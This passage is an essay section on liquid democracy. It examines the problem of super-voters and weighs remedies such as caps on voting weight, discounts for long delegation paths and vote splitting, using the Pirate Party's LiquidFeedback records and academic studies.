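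It is harder to judge whether weight earned through visibility is unfair. People cannot choose a delegate they have never heard of, and a famous campaigner may share more of their aims than anyone they know. If a thousand people examine her record and each decides to trust her, her fame has only helped them find her. But if most of them choose her because others have, far fewer than a thousand people have judged her for themselves. Fairness therefore depends more on how people chose than on whether the delegate is well known, and delegation records do not usually show how they chose.

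Forgotten delegations are easier to deal with. LiquidFeedback can require members to confirm their delegations regularly, and Valsangiacomo suggests inviting voters to renew or withdraw theirs. This would reduce the advantage of joining early, although members who missed the reminder would lose their representation.

Friendship networks limit the advantage of fame, but they favour people with many friends. Suppose everyone delegates to a friend picked at random, and each of your friends has ten friends. On average, you would receive ten direct delegations if you had 100 friends, but only half a delegation if you had five. Newcomers, shy people and those who live far from other members would tend to receive few delegations. They may also be more likely to lose their own votes, since people with few contacts often delegate in a loop.

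Choosing only among friends can disadvantage minorities too. Behrens and colleagues point out that a minority of 10 per cent, scattered across the country, can pool its votes behind a shared representative and have 10 per cent of the votes at the top level. Its members may not know one another, so they need a representative visible enough for them to find. Delegating only to friends spreads voting weight more evenly, but it does not clearly give people a more equal chance of being chosen or represented.

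### Losing track of a vote

Delegators may also complain that they cannot tell where their votes went. Valsangiacomo argues that they have a right to follow the whole delegation path, but she adds that a path can be public and still be hard to understand. Monitoring everyone along it would take more time than most people have. She recommends choosing the first delegate carefully, because a delegator who trusts that person's character can also trust them to pick the next delegate.

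This is a reasonable answer for someone who has no strong views on the issue. It fits less well with Blum and Zuber's view of representation, as Valsangiacomo reports it. They want delegates to balance voters' wishes against their own judgement, and they leave voters to decide when a disagreement has become unacceptable, which voters can do only if they notice it. On a path with four links, any of the four people after the voter could send the vote somewhere new. Software that notified members whenever their final representative changed would solve part of the problem without limiting anyone's weight.

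Voters may know their representative's name without knowing whether that person will consider the evidence. In the model of Dhillon and colleagues, some voters are partisans who support one side whatever the evidence. Well-meaning voters who cannot tell who the partisans are may delegate to them by mistake.

### Bribery and private deals

A delegate with 100 votes makes vote buying easier, because the buyer needs one secret agreement instead of a hundred. In *On Parameterized Complexity of Liquid Democracy*, Dey, Maiti and Sharma (2020) worry that election candidates would negotiate privately with super-voters instead of trying to win over the public.

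The usual reply to concerns about vote buying is that delegates vote in public, so their supporters can notice suspicious behaviour and leave. Ford points out that a public ballot also lets the buyer confirm that the delegate kept the bargain. If anyone may become a delegate, a buyer could even tell ordinary voters to register as delegates, perhaps representing only themselves, and then check how they voted.

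A platform could require a minimum number of supporters before someone can vote publicly as a delegate. Ford doubts that any threshold would be high enough to prevent corruption, since national politicians with millions of constituents often respond more to wealthy interests than to voters. The threshold would protect ordinary people from having to prove how they voted, but bribing super-voters would be as attractive as before.

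Deseriis notes that parliaments usually publish votes on policy but keep votes on internal appointments secret, which protects members from intimidation and bribery. A platform could similarly publish the ballots that delegates cast and hide who chose them. (Sealed delegation goes further by hiding everything until the count.) Secrecy is harder to apply to people in the middle of a delegation path. Their choice of delegate is private in one sense, but it also passes on the votes of other people, who have a reason to know about it.

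### Members who stop taking part

If one person holds a majority of the votes, nobody else's vote can change the result, and members may reasonably stop voting. The Pirates' records give this complaint some support. Deseriis reports that the top five delegates cast about a third of the votes in 2010, and that superdelegates could cast up to half in 2011.

But falling participation can itself increase delegates' share of the votes. A group of delegates with 40 votes has a third of the total when members cast 120 votes and half when they cast 80, even if nobody new delegates to them. Deseriis attributes the growing share to a decline in direct participation. The decline and the growing share can reinforce each other, since each direct voter who leaves makes the rest less influential.

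Most Pirates had stayed away from the start. Only a tenth of party members opened an account, and of about 3,600 who registered in 2010 and 2011, only 673 ever delegated. Deseriis's interviewees said that assigning and monitoring delegations took a lot of work. This work may have discouraged more people than the super-voters did, although some members did resent the leading delegates. Martin Delius, who coordinated the platform's introduction at the national level, said that members saw him and Haase as "a shadow cabinet", though neither sat on the party's board.

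Delegation also helps people take part when they would otherwise abstain. In the model of Dhillon and colleagues, the best result without delegation requires many poorly informed people to abstain, even if voting is no burden to them. With delegation and a sufficiently well-informed voter, every vote is counted, either directly or through a delegate. A limit on weight might therefore bring back some discouraged members but shut out others who only want to delegate.

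### A cap on weight

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of votes one person can hold. Behrens and colleagues raise an objection only against other limits, but Gölz and colleagues apply it to caps too. If the software refuses a delegation, the follower can copy the delegate's ballot instead. The delegate then keeps the same influence, but the public record no longer shows it.

Suppose a delegate has 100 delegators and the platform caps each delegate at 20 votes. The delegate's own vote and 19 delegated votes fit under the cap, so the other 81 delegators have to use their votes some other way. If all of them copy the delegate's ballot, the bloc still has 101 votes, and the cap hasn't reduced it. If a quarter of them copy it, the bloc has about 40.

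The smaller figure seems more realistic for people acting on their own. Pirate Party members who delegated rarely voted themselves, and copying a ballot takes effort every time. A platform can also hide ballots until voting closes, so followers have to ask the delegate. In The Liquid Democracy Journal's *Readers Asked LiquidFeedback Developers Answer*, the developers warn that publishing ballots early makes tactical voting easier.

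Copying a ballot also differs somewhat from delegating, because someone who copies it has to act on each issue and can see what they are supporting. This removes some of the passivity that critics dislike about delegation.

The objection is stronger when followers are organised. A celebrity can announce a voting recommendation to thousands of people at once, and skilled users can write programs that copy it automatically. A faction could appoint five delegates who promise to vote alike, and collect 100 votes under a cap of 20. People with little time or technical skill would lose the representation they wanted. Behrens and colleagues are right that this is unfair, although copying would not make a cap useless.

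A cap also requires enough people to vote directly. If no one can cast more than 20 votes, a group of 1,000 needs at least 50 people to vote directly for every vote to count. Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy*, study a system that selects who should vote and who should delegate, based partly on how burdensome each member finds voting. Such a system sometimes has to select reluctant members to vote because others trust them, and under a cap it may have to select more reluctant members.

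The right limit also depends on turnout. Turnout among the Pirates was so low that even a cap of 50 would have let one delegate decide a typical proposal. A cap set as a share of the votes cast would avoid this, but members would not know the exact limit until voting closed.

A cap addresses unequal influence better than it addresses the other complaints about super-voters. It also makes bribery harder, because a buyer needs to persuade several delegates, and it gives lesser-known members a chance to receive votes that the leading delegate cannot accept. It does not help people trace their votes, and may make this harder by pushing delegation off the platform. Asking members to name a second delegate, as Gölz and colleagues propose, would leave fewer people without a representative.

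### A discount for long paths

Another approach, which Paolo Boldi and colleagues call viscous democracy, is to make votes lose value each time they are passed on. The idea is that you probably trust your delegate's delegate less than your own delegate, and anyone further along even less.

Suppose Nina delegates to Omar, Omar to Pia and Pia to Quentin, who votes. If each step multiplies a vote by 0.8, Pia's vote is worth 0.8 when it reaches Quentin. Omar's is worth 0.8², or 0.64, and Nina's 0.8³, or 0.512. Quentin's total weight is

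1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 = 2.952.

Four people support Quentin's choice, but their votes add up to less than three. If three opponents vote directly, the smaller side wins.

| How Quentin's side votes | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|
| All four vote directly | 4 | 3 |
| Three delegate, without a discount | 4 | 3 |
| Three delegate, with a factor of 0.8 | 2.952 | 3 |
| Nina copies Quentin's ballot and the other two delegate | 3.44 | 3 |

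Nina can reverse the result by casting the same ballot herself. This breaks what The Liquid Democracy Journal calls equality of direct and delegating voters, the rule that copying your delegate's vote should not change the outcome. This objection is more serious here than for caps, because every delegator loses part of a vote, even those whose delegates have very little weight.

The arithmetic is the same as for expected voting weight, except that the missing fractions of votes disappear instead of being cast by other people. A discount therefore does little to limit the weight of the most popular delegates. With a factor of 0.8, someone with 100 direct delegators keeps a weight of 81, while the person at the end of a chain never has more than 5, however long the chain is. Since strong popularity effects lead people to delegate directly to the leader, a discount would penalise small chains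 of acquaintances much more than a celebrity's followers.

It is most useful for discouraging paths so long that people lose track of their votes. But power can still be concentrated when paths are short. In an example by Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues, one possible representative is at most two steps from everyone in the group but would cast all six votes.

Valsangiacomo mentions letting members decide how far their votes can be passed on. Behrens and colleagues object to this too. In their example, Alice has received 30 delegations, 20 of which can't go beyond her. If she delegates to Bob, he gets only 11 votes, including hers. If she instead asks how he is voting and copies his ballot, she can cast all 31 votes the same way he does. Behrens and colleagues see this as a reward for getting around the rules. However, those 20 people wanted Alice to vote. If she copies Bob, she does so under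 her own name and has to answer to them for it, so the limit still gives them at least part of what they wanted.

### Splitting a vote

Ford's original proposal let members divide their votes among several delegates. If 100 people who would have chosen the same celebrity each give half of their vote to a friend, the celebrity receives 50 votes instead of 100. Lesser-known people gain some weight, and one corrupt or absent delegate affects only part of each person's vote. But if everybody splits their vote between the same two celebrities, there are two super-voters instead of one. Gölz and colleagues found that splitting votes between two delegates added little when their system could already choose the less burdened one.

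Ford also considers rewarding people for spreading their votes. Someone who divides a vote equally among k delegates would give each of them 1/√k of a vote:

| Number of delegates | Votes each receives | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

A celebrity with 100 supporters would then have only as much power as four delegates who share 50 supporters equally. But this makes some people's votes count for more than others', because someone who votes directly has one vote while someone with four delegates has two. The celebrity could also nominate three assistants who promise to vote the same way. If all 100 supporters split their votes among the four, each would receive 50, and the bonus meant to weaken celebrities would have doubled the celebrity's bloc from 100 votes to 200.

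Ordinary splitting, where the parts add up to one vote, does not have this problem. Its main drawback is that members find it harder to hold anyone responsible. If two delegates each hold half of your vote and disagree, they cancel each other out, and you might as well have abstained. If four delegates hold equal parts and three vote yes and one votes no, you add a net half vote to the yes side.

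Each delegate may also pass their part on. A member with four delegates, each at the start of a separate path of three people, has twelve people to keep track of. The software could report how each part of the vote was used, but the member would still have to work out which delegate to replace, and many people delegate because they don't have time for such work.
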